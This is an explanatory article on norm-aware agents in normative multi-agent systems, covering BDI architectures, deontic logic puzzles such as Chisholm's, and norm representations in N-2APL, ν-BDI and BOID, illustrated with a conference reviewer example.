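# Norm-aware agents in normative multi-agent systems

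## Agents, norms and the systems that govern them

A normative multi-agent system is a group of interacting computer programs, called agents, together with explicit rules, called norms, about what each agent must do, may do and must not do. Agents can break the norms, but doing so usually brings a penalty, such as a fine or a loss of reputation. A norm-aware agent takes the norms and penalties into account before it acts, and it can decide to break a norm when that serves its goals better.

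The field borrows from sociology, legal theory and deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission). Its central problem, which comes from computing, is how to get orderly behaviour from programs that nobody controls as a whole.

### Autonomous agents and open systems

*Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) uses Michael Wooldridge's textbook definition of an agent as a program capable of flexible autonomous action. A program is autonomous if it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. It is flexible if it responds to changes in its surroundings, takes the initiative, and interacts with other agents.

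When one team writes all the agents in a system, it can coordinate them by changing their code. If two delivery robots keep blocking each other in a corridor, for example, the team can program both to keep to the right. This isn't possible in an open multi-agent system, where agents may have different internal designs and goals, they come and go freely, and nobody can predict how they will interact.

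In an electronic marketplace, for example, each trading program belongs to a trader, and the market operator cannot modify it to make it pay on time. The operator does not have the source code, and the owner has no reason to accept a change that costs money. Even if every current program were changed, new ones would arrive without the change. The operator does control the environment in which the agents trade, so it can publish rules, monitor what the agents do, and attach consequences to their actions.

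How much this helps the operator is debatable. Boella and colleagues report a contrary finding by Davidsson and Johansson that the more open a society of agents is, the more its norm-governed behaviour depends on the agents' owners and designers. In a closed society, the designers of the environment can secure much of that behaviour themselves. This is one reason the field has worked on the internal design of agents as well as the institutions around them.

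### The reviewer and the family emergency

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) gives an example that illustrates most of the difficulties. An agent has agreed to review papers for a conference. Once the organisers assign it a paper, it must return the review before they start notifying authors, say by five o'clock on Friday. If it misses the deadline, the organisers blacklist it and its reputation suffers. Then a family emergency comes up that cannot wait and matters more to the agent than the review.

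If there is time for both, the agent only has to schedule them, dealing with the emergency first and then writing the review. Suppose instead that it owes two reviews and the emergency leaves time for one. The review of paper 1 is due earlier, but a late review of paper 2 would bring the heavier sanction. A rational agent should then review paper 2 and miss the deadline for paper 1. If the emergency takes up all the time until Friday, the agent should miss both deadlines.

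The agent needs to rank its possible losses, though it may not need to put numbers on them. Alechina and colleagues assume that it can rank a late review for a major conference as worse than one for an informal workshop, but not that it can work out how many late workshop reviews would be as bad as one late conference review.

### The belief-desire-intention model

Most of the agents in this literature are BDI agents, programmed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1987 described practical reasoning as weighing conflicting considerations in light of what one believes and wants. As de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan explain in their 2020 survey, *BDI Agent Architectures*, an agent in Bratman's account first deliberates about which state of affairs to bring about, then uses means-ends reasoning to decide how, in practice by adopting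 a ready-made recipe.

An agent's beliefs, desires and intentions are data structures with psychological names. Beliefs are a database of facts about the environment, the agent itself and other agents. Desires, which programmers more often call goals, are states to achieve. Intentions are the goals the agent has committed to and the plans it has adopted for them.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, used air traffic control to argue that an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. A system that sequences arriving aircraft gets wind readings only from some aircraft at some times, so it has to store its best estimate of the wind as a belief. It also has many objectives (land one flight at 19:00, land another at 19:01, use the runway as fully as possible) and may not be able to meet them all, so it needs a record of its desires, meaning what it is trying to achieve and how much each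 objective matters.

Rao and Georgeff argue that the system also needs intentions, because the wind can change while it is still calculating or while the aircraft are flying to the calculated times. If the system recalculates everything at each change, it spends its time calculating, but if it never recalculates, it may carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. They propose that the system store its chosen course of action as an intention and reconsider it only when something significant happens.

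An interpreter, the program that runs the agent, repeats a short cycle. For the reviewer, one pass might go as follows.

1. Perceive. A message assigning paper 1 arrives from the conference, and the interpreter puts it in a queue of events.
2. Update beliefs. The agent's database now includes the fact that it has paper 1 to review.
3. Select a goal. Among the things it could pursue, some of them incompatible, the agent settles on having the review finished.
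4. Pick a plan. The agent searches its plan library for a rule whose trigger matches the event and whose conditions hold according to its current beliefs. One rule might suit papers in the reviewer's own field, and another might begin by asking a colleague for help.
5. Execute. The agent carries out the next step of the plan, such as downloading the paper, and the cycle starts again.

The agent checks for new events after each step, so it can learn of the emergency after downloading the paper but before reading it. When a step is itself a goal ("form a view of the proofs"), the agent finds a plan for that goal and stacks it on top of the first plan. An unrelated outside event starts a new intention with its own stack, so an agent may have several intentions under way at once. In Rao and Georgeff's version, the agent ends each pass by dropping goals that it has achieved and goals that have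 become impossible.

At run time, the agent only chooses plans from a library that a programmer wrote. Rao and Georgeff accepted this limit deliberately. Their idealised interpreter reasons over everything that follows logically from its beliefs, and they acknowledged that this depends on procedures no computer can carry out in general. Their practical version stores simple facts about the present and relies on prepared plans. This was enough to run their air-traffic system, OASIS, which was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data in 1995. OASIS ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft plus a handful for sequencing and coordination.

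How firmly an agent holds to its intentions is a design choice that affects how it can respond to norms. Rao and Georgeff describe a blindly committed agent, which refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent gives up a commitment when its beliefs change, and an open-minded agent also does so when its desires change. If the reviewer is busy with a private project when the conference assigns it a paper, the project is still achievable, so a single-minded reviewer has no reason to drop it. Only an open-minded reviewer can let the new obligation displace the project, and then only if obligations are among the things that motivate it.

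The standard model of an agent includes beliefs, desires and intentions, but not obligations. Rao and Georgeff argued that the three attitudes are necessary but explicitly declined to call them adequate, noting that sociologists and some researchers in distributed AI doubted that three were enough. Twenty-five years later, de Silva and colleagues excluded architectures with further attitudes, such as obligations, from their survey because these fall outside Bratman's original concept.

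### Norms and normative systems

In everyday use, "norm" can mean either what people typically do or what they are supposed to do. Research on norm-aware agents mostly uses the second sense, in which a norm is a rule stating what an agent must, may or must not do and under what conditions, often with a sanction. For example, if most reviewers submit on the last day, that is a regularity, whereas the requirement to submit by Friday is a norm and would still be one if half of them were late.

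Norms differ from most of what programmers write because agents can violate them. A typical specification excludes unwanted behaviour. John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa complained in 1993 that system designers had mostly ignored the difference between how a system should behave and how it does behave. Designers therefore had no way to specify what should happen after an illegal but possible act. Boella and colleagues make the same point by calling norms soft constraints. Because an agent can violate a soft constraint, the system has to monitor behaviour and respond to it.

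Boella and colleagues define a normative multi-agent system by two conditions. The agents can decide whether to follow norms that the system represents explicitly, and the normative system specifies how, and how far, the agents can change those norms. The second condition responds to an earlier definition by Andrew Jones and José Carmo, in which norms govern the agents' interactions, but agents may violate them. Boella and colleagues objected that this gave agents no control over the norms.

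Much of the programming work does without that control. In the approach Alechina and colleagues use, an organisation separate from the agents runs a continuous loop. It observes what the agents do, evaluates the effects on the environment, determines which norms now apply to whom, checks for violations, and imposes sanctions. For the conference, this organisation is the software that records who has which paper and tracks the date. The loop has no step in which reviewers vote to move the deadline, so the system is incomplete by the stricter definition, but it still raises the question of what a reviewer should do on Friday.

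Neither account of the system specifies how an agent works internally, and Boella and colleagues say explicitly that their definition assumes nothing about this. Norm-awareness is a property of the individual agent, so it needs its own definition.

### What makes an agent norm-aware

Alechina and colleagues call an agent norm-aware if it reasons about its goals, the norms that apply to it and the sanctions for violating them before it chooses and carries out a plan. Such an agent can violate a norm and accept the sanction when that serves its overall interests.

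A programmer can instead compile the rule into a reviewer agent's plans. One such plan might be to read a paper when it arrives, write the review and submit it by Friday. This agent complies, and in an ordinary week an observer could not tell it from a norm-aware one. But its program contains only steps that happen to satisfy the obligation, not the obligation itself. In a family emergency, the agent cannot weigh the emergency against the deadline because it has no record of the penalty for lateness. The programmer can add exceptions for family emergencies, illness or a clash with a more important conference, but someone must foresee each case. If the organisers double the penalty or move the date, someone must find and rewrite every plan that depended on the old rule.

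The norm-aware reviewer receives the obligation as data while the program is running, in a message that specifies what the agent must bring about, by when, and what will happen otherwise. The same library of plans can therefore be used for conferences with different rules. BDI programmers had already benefited from this kind of separation. Rao and Georgeff report that when developers of an air-combat simulation replaced FORTRAN rules for pilot behaviour with explicit plans, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day.

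An agent given explicit norms must still reason with them to be norm-aware. To decide about Friday, the reviewer must know the deadlines of its goals and obligations, which plans would achieve them, how long each plan takes, which plans can run at the same time, and whether any would breach a prohibition. Conventional BDI languages typically gave programmers little help with this, so Alechina and colleagues designed a new language, N-2APL, to support this reasoning.

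One can fairly object to calling such an agent normative at all. The sociologist Göran Therborn, whom Boella and colleagues discuss, distinguishes normative action, which comes from wanting to do the right thing, from action that aims at some further end. The reviewer in N-2APL acts for a further end. Alechina and colleagues state in a footnote that it acts to avoid sanctions and need not regard fulfilled obligations as desirable in themselves. Without the blacklist, this reviewer would have no reason to write the review. The definition of norm-awareness allows other motives, however. It requires that norms enter into deliberation but leaves open how much weight they carry and why.

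### The field in outline

In 1992 Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed social laws for artificial agents, restrictions that a designer works out in advance to keep the agents out of one another's way. Agents under such laws do not decide whether to comply, but later in the decade researchers turned to agents that do. Conte, Falcone and Sartor (1999) listed as open problems how agents can acquire norms, how they can violate them, and how they can be autonomous while subject to them. Dignum (1999), in *Autonomous agents with norms*, sketched a BDI-based architecture with norms at three levels: private, contractual, and the conventions of a society.

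In the 2000s, researchers produced working designs for both agents and the systems around them. Agent architectures such as BOID added obligations to beliefs, intentions and desires. Electronic institutions used software to define the roles and norms of a group and apply them while its members interacted. The field also acquired a name and its own meetings, with a symposium on normative multi-agent systems in April 2005 and later seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The preface to a later Dagstuhl volume, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, describes how interest widened from the cognition of single agents to agents in a society.

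In the 2010s, research focused on programming languages with built-in norms, such as N-2APL, and on the theory of what a monitor with a limited view can establish about violations. All of this work assumed that somebody writes the agent's plans, and by 2020 that assumption needed defending. *Agent programming in the cognitive era* (Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the claim that developers will train intelligent systems instead of programming them with the view that machine learning alone is not enough for autonomous systems. A policy learned by trial and error has no plan library to check against a prohibition and no obvious place to add a new obligation. By 2024, researchers were also reporting norms that emerged through repeated interaction among agents built on large language models, without anyone programming them.

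## Representing obligations, prohibitions, permissions and violations

To weigh an obligation, an agent needs it represented in a form its program can compute with. Logicians write obligations as formulas and study what follows from them, while programmers write them as records with fields for the condition, deadline and penalty. Programmers adopted the logicians' vocabulary but not most of their inference rules, partly because of a puzzle about broken obligations.

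### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic became a branch of symbolic logic in 1951, when Georg Henrik von Wright modelled it on the logic of necessity and possibility. The best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic. If p is any statement and ¬p its denial, O p means that p is obligatory. The other two operators are abbreviations:

- F p, "p is forbidden", stands for O ¬p.
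- P p, "p is permitted", stands for ¬O ¬p, meaning that there is no obligation to the contrary.

Starting from O is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains that one could instead start from permission or prohibition and define the others in terms of it.

The formulas get their meaning from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. A world is acceptable if everything obligatory happens in it. O p is true if p holds in every acceptable world, P p if it holds in at least one, and F p if it holds in none. The system assumes that there is always at least one acceptable world, so O p and O ¬p can never both be true. In addition, O p and O(p → q), where the arrow means "if … then", together imply O q.

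The actual world need not be an acceptable one. If r stands for "the review arrives by Friday", then O r and ¬r can both be true, and together they describe a violation. In the 1950s Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining obligation through violation, so that O p means that if p fails, a sanction necessarily becomes due.

Some of the inferences are odd, though. Criado Pacheco, in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, describes Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. This may not trouble a logician, but an agent that turned every derived obligation into a goal could achieve this one by burning the letter.

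### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man called Jones whose neighbours need his help. Four things are true of him:

1. Jones ought to go and help: O g.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O ¬t.
4. He does not go: ¬g.

The rule that Jones must not tell them he is coming if he stays at home is a contrary-to-duty obligation, since it applies only when he fails in his duty to go. The four sentences are compatible, and none follows from the others. But O g and O(g → t) together give O t, while ¬g and ¬g → O ¬t give O ¬t. The logic does not allow both O t and O ¬t, so the four formulas are inconsistent, even though they describe an ordinary violation.

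Giving the two conditionals the same form does not solve the problem, because it makes one of the four sentences redundant. If O stands in front of both, the contrary-to-duty rule becomes O(¬g → ¬t), which already follows from O g. So does O(¬g → t), as does an obligation to do anything else if Jones stays at home. If O stands inside both, the rule about telling the neighbours becomes g → O t, which follows from the fact that Jones doesn't go.

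The logic only sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Jones goes to help his neighbours in every acceptable world, but among the worlds where he stays at home, the logic cannot rank those where he misleads them below those where he doesn't. The same problem arises for a reviewer agent that has missed its deadline. It can no longer reach an acceptable world, but it still has to decide whether to warn the organisers or keep quiet.

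Another simple way to avoid the paradox is to drop the rule against opposed obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* examines this with a different case, in which you promise to help a friend on Friday and ought to apologise on Saturday if you don't. Without the rule there is no formal contradiction, but you still have an obligation to apologise and an obligation not to. The remaining rules then make everything both obligatory and forbidden. They also imply that you ought to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it, a result known as the pragmatic oddity.

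### Conditional obligations and rules

A more promising repair is to rank worlds from better to worse. In conditional, or dyadic, deontic logic, O(q | p) means "given p, q is obligatory". On an early account by Bengt Hansson, it is true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. Jones goes and tells his neighbours in the best worlds overall, but he doesn't tell them in the best of the worlds where he stays at home, so all four sentences can be true together.

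But Jones has stayed at home, and on this account he still cannot infer an unconditional obligation not to tell. To do so he needs factual detachment, which derives an unconditional obligation from a conditional one and the fact that its condition holds. Adding factual detachment without limits brings the contradiction back if obligations can still be chained, so that "he ought to go" and "if he goes, he ought to tell" imply "he ought to tell". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common compromise, which allows factual detachment only once the condition is settled and nobody can change it, as happens for the reviewer at five o'clock on Friday.

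James Forrester's example of the gentle murder shows why detachment needs some restriction. Suppose that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If detachment required only that he is going to kill her, he would be obliged to kill her gently even while he could still avoid killing her.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones separate ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, you ought to keep your promise and not apologise, but once you have decided to break it, you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which obligation should guide action, since nobody can comply with both. It suggests that the two are ordinary obligations in force at different times. This reading of "ought" is debatable, but it is close to what programmers do.

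Other approaches treat norms as rules. In defeasible deontic logic, a conditional obligation is a rule that holds unless an exception applies. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, assumes that norms are neither true nor false, so it makes no sense to apply "and" or "not" to them as if they were statements. Criado Pacheco describes a norm in this logic as a pair (a, x), where x becomes mandatory when condition a holds. A prohibition is a pair (a, ¬x). The system takes the facts as input and returns what is mandatory as output.

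Jones's norms then become three pairs: (always, go), (go, tell) and (not go, not tell). If the input is that he does not go, the first and third pairs match, so the output is that he must go and must not tell. There is no contradiction, provided the system doesn't feed its outputs back in as inputs. But the pragmatic oddity remains, because Jones must still make the visit and also keep quiet about it. Removing the oddity requires a way to withdraw the obligation to go once it is too late.

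### The norm as a record

Alechina and colleagues include a deadline in their conditional norm for this purpose. They write an obligation as a tuple, or ordered list, (c, O(i, o), d, s). If condition c holds, agent i must bring about a state in which o is true before deadline d. Otherwise, the organisation will update the environment with sanction s. The four fields for the conference reviewer are as follows.

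- **Condition.** The conference is collecting reviews, and the organisers have assigned the paper to this reviewer. Both are facts about the environment, which the organisation can check without looking inside the agent.
- **Obligation.** This reviewer must bring it about that the conference has the review. The norm fixes the result and leaves the method open.
- **Deadline.** The start of the notification phase. An agent can't plan around a phase, so Alechina and colleagues assume that it corresponds to a clock time, such as 5pm on Friday.
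- **Sanction.** The reviewer's name goes on the blacklist. This too is a fact about the environment, which the organisation makes true.

The O in this tuple is a label that determines how the program handles the record. The axioms of deontic logic do not apply to it, so nobody can derive an obligation to return the review or burn it. Two norms with opposite targets can both be in the database without producing a contradiction, but the agent then needs another way to handle the conflict. The sanction field recalls Anderson's definition, except that the penalty no longer follows by necessity. The organisation has to notice the violation and impose the penalty.

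*BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues) describes ν-BDI, a BDI architecture in which the agent keeps norms among its beliefs. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) defines norms for an agent that plans with actions of known duration.

| | Alechina and colleagues | Meneguzzi and colleagues | Shams and colleagues |
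|---|---|---|---|
| What activates the norm | A state of the environment | A state, as the agent believes it to be | The completion of an action |
| What it governs | States | Actions or beliefs about states | Actions |
| When it ends | At a deadline | When an expiry condition holds | A fixed time after activation |
| Penalty | A change to the environment | Not part of the norm | A number |

A definition of a prohibition needs to specify whether starting the forbidden action is enough to violate it. In the earthquake scenario of Shams and colleagues, one norm forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks, with a penalty of 5 for violations. Their definition allows a prohibition to cover either starting an action within the period or both starting and finishing it. Building a shelter takes four time units, so no agent could break this norm if only a finished shelter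 counted.

### From activation to expiry

A conditional norm takes effect only when its condition becomes true. When the conference is collecting reviews and the organisers assign paper 1 to a reviewer, the organisation creates a norm instance and sends it to the reviewer as an event: obligation(reviewer, review of paper 1, notification, blacklist). The event omits the condition because it has already been met. If the organisers later assign paper 2 to the same reviewer, the norm produces a second instance, and the reviewer may fulfil one and violate the other.

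In N-2APL, the reviewer agent stores the obligation as a goal with a deadline and ranks it by how much it wants to avoid the sanction. It stores prohibitions separately and checks the effects of its plans against them. This separation is practical in a BDI agent because the agent looks for a plan to achieve each goal, and refraining from something requires no plan. Standard deontic logic doesn't need the separation, since the prohibition F p is equivalent to the obligation O ¬p.

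In ν-BDI, the agent creates the norm instances itself. Whenever its beliefs change, it activates each norm whose activation condition holds and whose expiry condition does not, unless an identical instance is already active. Each activation gets a new identifier, which distinguishes this year's missed deadline from last year's. The state that activates a norm never counts as a violation of it. Meneguzzi and colleagues reason that an agent may have no control over what activates a norm, and becomes responsible for complying only once it knows the norm is active.

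Obligations and prohibitions differ in when their outcomes become certain. The reviewer fulfils its obligation when the review arrives, and nothing it does later can turn this into a violation. If the review doesn't arrive, the program can't record a violation until the obligation expires. Violating a prohibition is final as soon as it happens, but the program can confirm compliance only when the prohibition expires. Meneguzzi and colleagues save computation by having the agent record the outcome and stop checking once the outcome is certain.

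Checking only for the first violation is a problem when sanctions can repeat. Under the scheme of Alechina and colleagues, an unfulfilled obligation brings one sanction, but each violation of a prohibition brings a new one. If a conference forbids papers longer than eight pages, an author who submits three overlong papers has all three rejected without review. A ν-BDI agent that stops checking after the first overlong paper knows that the author broke the rule but not how many times.

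After the deadline, the N-2APL reviewer drops any plan to write the review, even though organisers usually still want late reviews. It does so because it can no longer avoid the sanction and goals in N-2APL have no value after their deadlines. Meneguzzi and colleagues also let obligations expire at their deadlines, though they concede in a footnote that the duty to pay a tax continues after its due date.

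A second norm can cover this case. The sanction for one norm can activate another because the sanction is a fact about the environment, and a norm's condition tests such facts. The organisers could add a norm requiring a blacklisted reviewer to deliver the overdue review by Monday or lose its place on the committee. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it causes no contradiction because the Friday obligation has expired by the time the Monday one begins. Meneguzzi and colleagues mention that the recorded violation in ν-BDI could also activate another norm, but they leave this for future work.

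The method depends on the order of events. It suits the promise, where the apology comes a day after the failure, but it doesn't help Jones, who has to decide while he can still go whether to tell his neighbours he is coming. His obligation to go has not yet expired, so a program advising him would need something like a ranking of the worlds in which he stays at home.

### Achieving and maintaining

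The obligation to return a review is an obligation to achieve a state, which only has to come about once before the deadline. An obligation to keep a submission confidential until publication is an obligation to maintain a state, so a single lapse violates it. Meneguzzi and colleagues distinguish the two but implement only obligations to achieve.

An obligation to maintain a state behaves like a prohibition on its opposite. For example, an obligation to keep the paper confidential until publication amounts to a prohibition on disclosing it before then. In either form, the program can detect a violation at once but can confirm compliance only at publication. A language with prohibitions can therefore express many maintenance obligations indirectly.

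Confusing the two can change what a norm requires. In the earthquake scenario, the agent must "stop water distribution for 2 time units" after detecting poison. Under the definition that Shams and colleagues give, an agent complies with an obligation by carrying out the required action within the time limit, so it could comply by shutting off the water and immediately turning it on again. A person would probably take the norm to mean that the water stays off for all 2 time units.

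### Two meanings of permission

In standard deontic logic, an act is permitted if it is not forbidden. Shams and colleagues apply this rule to their agents, which may do anything that a norm doesn't explicitly prohibit. The agents don't need to store permissions, because they can check the prohibitions instead.

This makes every act obligatory, forbidden or optional, even if no authority has ever considered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of storing people's search data on a website before any law dealt with the practice. Adding an operator for "according to this normative system" allows for a system that has no ruling on an act. An agent entering an unfamiliar institution might reasonably be more careful about an act that the rules do not mention than about one that they expressly allow.

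An explicit permission can also create an exception to a prohibition, which the absence of a prohibition cannot do. Suppose the conference forbids papers over eight pages but permits survey papers to run to twelve. The permission changes what authors may do only because the prohibition exists, so the program has to store it as a rule that blocks the prohibition for survey papers. Criado Pacheco reports work by Boella and van der Torre in which permissions add exceptions to a normative system in this way. The same work covers permissions addressed to rule-makers, which a higher authority issues to limit what lower authorities may forbid. For example, a scientific society can guarantee authors the right to post their papers online, and no conference under it may take that right away.

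A permission written as an exception deliberately overlaps with a prohibition, so it needs a rule about which norm prevails. Meneguzzi and colleagues regard it as undesirable for norms to prohibit and permit the same action, much like a conflict between a prohibition and an obligation. ν-BDI avoids the question by defining permission as ¬O¬ and leaving it out of the working language.

### Constraints on variables

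Many norms apply to a range of cases, such as a rule that keeps rescue workers out of all flooded areas. In a simple norm language, the designer has to write either a blanket ban on movement or a separate norm for each place. Meneguzzi and colleagues instead attach constraints to the variables in a norm. One of their examples limits an agent's movements to positions with X between 100 and 500 and Y between 5 and 45. If coordinates are whole numbers, that one norm replaces 16,441 separate ones. A prohibition covers every value that satisfies the constraints, while an obligation requires only one such value.

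Their flood scenario shows how this works. There are five areas, and only area 1 is at high risk. The agent has a plan to isolate area 1, evacuate its people to a safer area Y, and deploy emergency services from another area Z, where Z has a higher number than Y. Two norms apply:

- Nobody may evacuate people into an area while that area is unsafe.
- Once a high-risk area X is clear of people, emergency services must deploy to it from an area Z with X + 1 ≤ Z ≤ X + 3. The obligation ends when X is secure.

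In this model, isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. The first step of the plan therefore activates a prohibition on evacuating anyone into area 2. After the evacuation, area 1 is clear and the obligation becomes active, with Z limited to areas 2, 3 and 4.

The agent can assign values to Y and Z in six ways. Three of them send people into area 2, which violates the prohibition. Two of the others deploy from area 5, which is outside the permitted range. The remaining option is to evacuate to area 3 and deploy from area 4. Earlier architectures might have withdrawn the whole plan because some versions break a norm, but this agent keeps the plan and avoids the offending values.

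The result is not fully satisfactory, because the agent can fulfil the obligation without making area 1 secure. Deploying from area 4 counts as the required action, but under the paper's definitions it moves nobody, since Lee, the only emergency worker in the example, is in area 3. To send Lee, the agent must deploy from area 3, and then the only lower-numbered area available for the evacuees is area 2, where it is not allowed to send them.

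A norm requiring area 1 to be secure, rather than requiring the agent to perform a deployment, would have exposed the problem. ν-BDI can express norms about states and norms about actions, and Meneguzzi and colleagues defend having both. They point out that the law forbids some ways of coming under the influence of opiates but not the state itself, so a heroin user breaks it and a patient on prescribed morphine does not. In the flood, the result is what matters, and a norm about actions lets the agent comply without helping anyone.

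## Obligation as a motive alongside desire

An agent that stores a norm still needs a reason to act on it. In N-2APL that reason is the sanction, so the reviewer agent writes its review to avoid being blacklisted. Other researchers have designed agents in which an obligation produces goals directly, as a desire does, even if nobody would punish a violation. The designer of such an agent must decide what it does when its obligations and desires conflict.

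### Recognising, adopting and complying with a norm

Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum (1999), in *Autonomous Norm Acceptance*, treated accepting a norm as a decision that an autonomous agent makes. The agent first has to recognise the norm, which means believing that a rule is in force and applies to it. If the reviewer receives a message that reviews are due on Friday, it has to work out whether the organisers sent it and whether the deadline covers workshop papers. It then decides whether to adopt the norm by making the required result one of its own goals. It complies if it delivers the review on time.

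An agent can recognise a review deadline without adopting the goal of meeting it, or adopt the goal and later drop it because of a family emergency. It can also comply without adopting the norm, for instance by finishing the review early to free up the rest of its week.

*Deliberate Normative Agents* (Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues, 2000) proposed an architecture for norm-aware agents in which norms influence which goals the agent generates and selects, and which plans it makes and chooses. The BOID architecture, which appeared a year later, concentrates on goal generation and gives an exact procedure for it.

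### How BOID generates goals

*The BOID architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) presents a design for an agent that faces more demands than it can meet and must choose which obligations and desires to follow. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. The agent has a component for each of these attitudes, and each component contains conditional rules of the form a ↪ b. In the belief component, "rain ↪ wet streets" is an expectation about the world. In the obligation component, a ↪ b means that once a is a fact or a goal, b should become a goal too, unless it contradicts something the agent has already derived.

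These rules are defaults, as in Raymond Reiter's default logic. A default lets a program draw a conclusion as long as it doesn't contradict the program's earlier conclusions. The agent applies its rules one after another to build an extension, a set of statements describing a situation that it expects or aims to bring about.

1. Start with the agent's observations, which no rule can override.
2. Find every rule whose condition is in the set and whose conclusion neither contradicts the set nor is already in it.
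3. Apply the rule with the highest priority and add its conclusion to the set.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when no rule applies.

A priority function assigns each rule a number. The 2001 version applies the rule with the lowest number first, whereas *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) applies the one with the highest. It also adds the requirement that a conclusion be new. Without this, the top rule would still be applicable after use, so the agent would keep applying it and never reach the others.

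The finished extension goes to a planning component, which works out the actions. The agent then updates its four components and observes its surroundings again. The goals it has chosen become prior intentions in the next round.

Belief rules normally have the highest priority. Broersen and colleagues explain why with an example from Richmond Thomason. An agent wants a long vacation but believes that it can't get time off work and that it can't take a vacation without time off. If the belief rules are applied first, the agent concludes that it won't have a vacation, and this blocks the desire. If the desire is applied first, the extension contains both a vacation and no time off, which is wishful thinking.

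### A trip to a conference

Broersen and colleagues list fifteen kinds of conflict, one for each combination of components that can be involved. Their example of a conflict among all four is a trip to a conference. The agent intends to go and is obliged not to spend too much. It can stay within budget by combining a cheap flight with a better hotel, or an expensive flight with a budget hotel. It wants the better hotel but believes the secretary has already booked an expensive flight.

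The table shows the six rules and their priorities for a social agent, which puts obligations before desires, and a selfish agent, which does the reverse. Rules with lower numbers go first.

| Component | Rule | Social agent | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | The flight is expensive | 1 | 1 |
| Belief | Within budget ↪ cheap flight and better hotel | 2 | 2 |
| Belief | Within budget ↪ expensive flight and budget hotel | 3 | 3 |
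| Intention | Go to the conference | 4 | 4 |
| Obligation | Going to the conference ↪ stay within budget | 5 | 6 |
| Desire | Stay in the better hotel | 6 | 5 |

The original paper has the hotels swapped in the two budget rules, which doesn't match its description of the trip or its results.

The social agent starts with the expensive flight and adds the conference. Neither budget rule applies yet, because staying within budget is not in the set. The agent then applies the obligation, which adds staying within budget, and returns to the belief rules. The rule with the cheap flight contradicts the expensive flight already in the set, so the agent applies the rule with the expensive flight and adds the budget hotel. The desire for the better hotel now contradicts the set, so the agent leaves it out. The agent will take the expensive flight to the conference and stay in a budget hotel, within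 its budget.

The selfish agent also starts with the expensive flight and the conference, but then adds the better hotel. Broersen and colleagues give this as the final result. But by their definition, the obligation should still apply, because nothing in the set states that the agent is over budget. The agent would then aim to stay within budget while taking the expensive flight and the better hotel.

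The programmer can solve this by adding the belief that an expensive flight and a better hotel together exceed the budget. The agent applies the new rule before it reaches the obligation, so the obligation then contradicts the set. The procedure only detects explicit contradictions, so the programmer has to write down every incompatibility that matters.

### Agent types

An agent type is an order of precedence among the four components. The simplest types rank only two, such as obligations before desires, and twelve such types are possible. There are twenty-four ways to rank all four, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, which they call realistic.

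The letters in each agent type's name show its order of precedence. BOID, BIOD and BODI are social because obligations come before desires, while BDOI, BDIO and BIDO are selfish. In BIOD and BIDO, intentions come before both obligations and desires, which makes these agents stable, or "simple-minded". If a BIOD agent intends to go to the cinema and then learns that it ought to visit its mother, it still goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider, so even a social agent can violate an obligation.

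An agent type can also leave some components unranked. Dastani and van der Torre describe an agent that can afford only one of three things: settling a debt, which it ought to do; attending a conference, which it intends to do; or going on holiday, which it wants to do. The first time, it pays the debt. When it is in debt again, it chooses the conference, and it takes the holiday only after the conference is cancelled and its mother offers to pay. This agent ranks obligations and intentions above desires but has no fixed preference between the first two. Its friend tries to book the holiday first and attends the conference only because the travel agencies have sold out. Dastani and van der Torre count 144 such partial orders.

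Broersen and colleagues tried out the types on their examples using a prototype in Prolog, a logic programming language. They acknowledge that the version producing a single extension ranks rules in a fairly standard way, so BOID might serve mainly as a guide for grouping rules into components. Worked examples can show that a type behaves as its designer intended, but not that a fixed order suits a real application. *Programming BOID Agents* (2004) later added a language for handling conflicts between attitudes and plans.

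None of these types needs a sanction to act on an obligation. In this respect, a social BOID agent resembles a person who has internalised a norm, meaning that they once complied because of rewards or punishments but now follow the norm as an end in itself. Social scientists use the concept of internalisation to distinguish following norms from giving in to coercion.

BOID doesn't model internalisation. Broersen and colleagues classify obligations as external motives and desires as internal ones, and their procedure never turns one into the other. A programmer could imitate internalisation by copying a rule from the obligation component into the desire component, so that even a selfish agent would give it the priority of a desire.

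### Working out the consequences first

Broersen and colleagues' agent completes every candidate extension before choosing one. It does not resolve each conflict as soon as two rules clash, because a choice can create further obligations.

In an example taken from earlier work by Frank Dignum and others, Al has promised to do a task for Bob and an incompatible task for Chris. If he decides not to do Bob's task, he has to tell Bob. Comparing only the two tasks would leave out this duty, since it arises only if Al lets Bob down. Bob's task might be trivial, but failing to warn him would make Al look unreliable.

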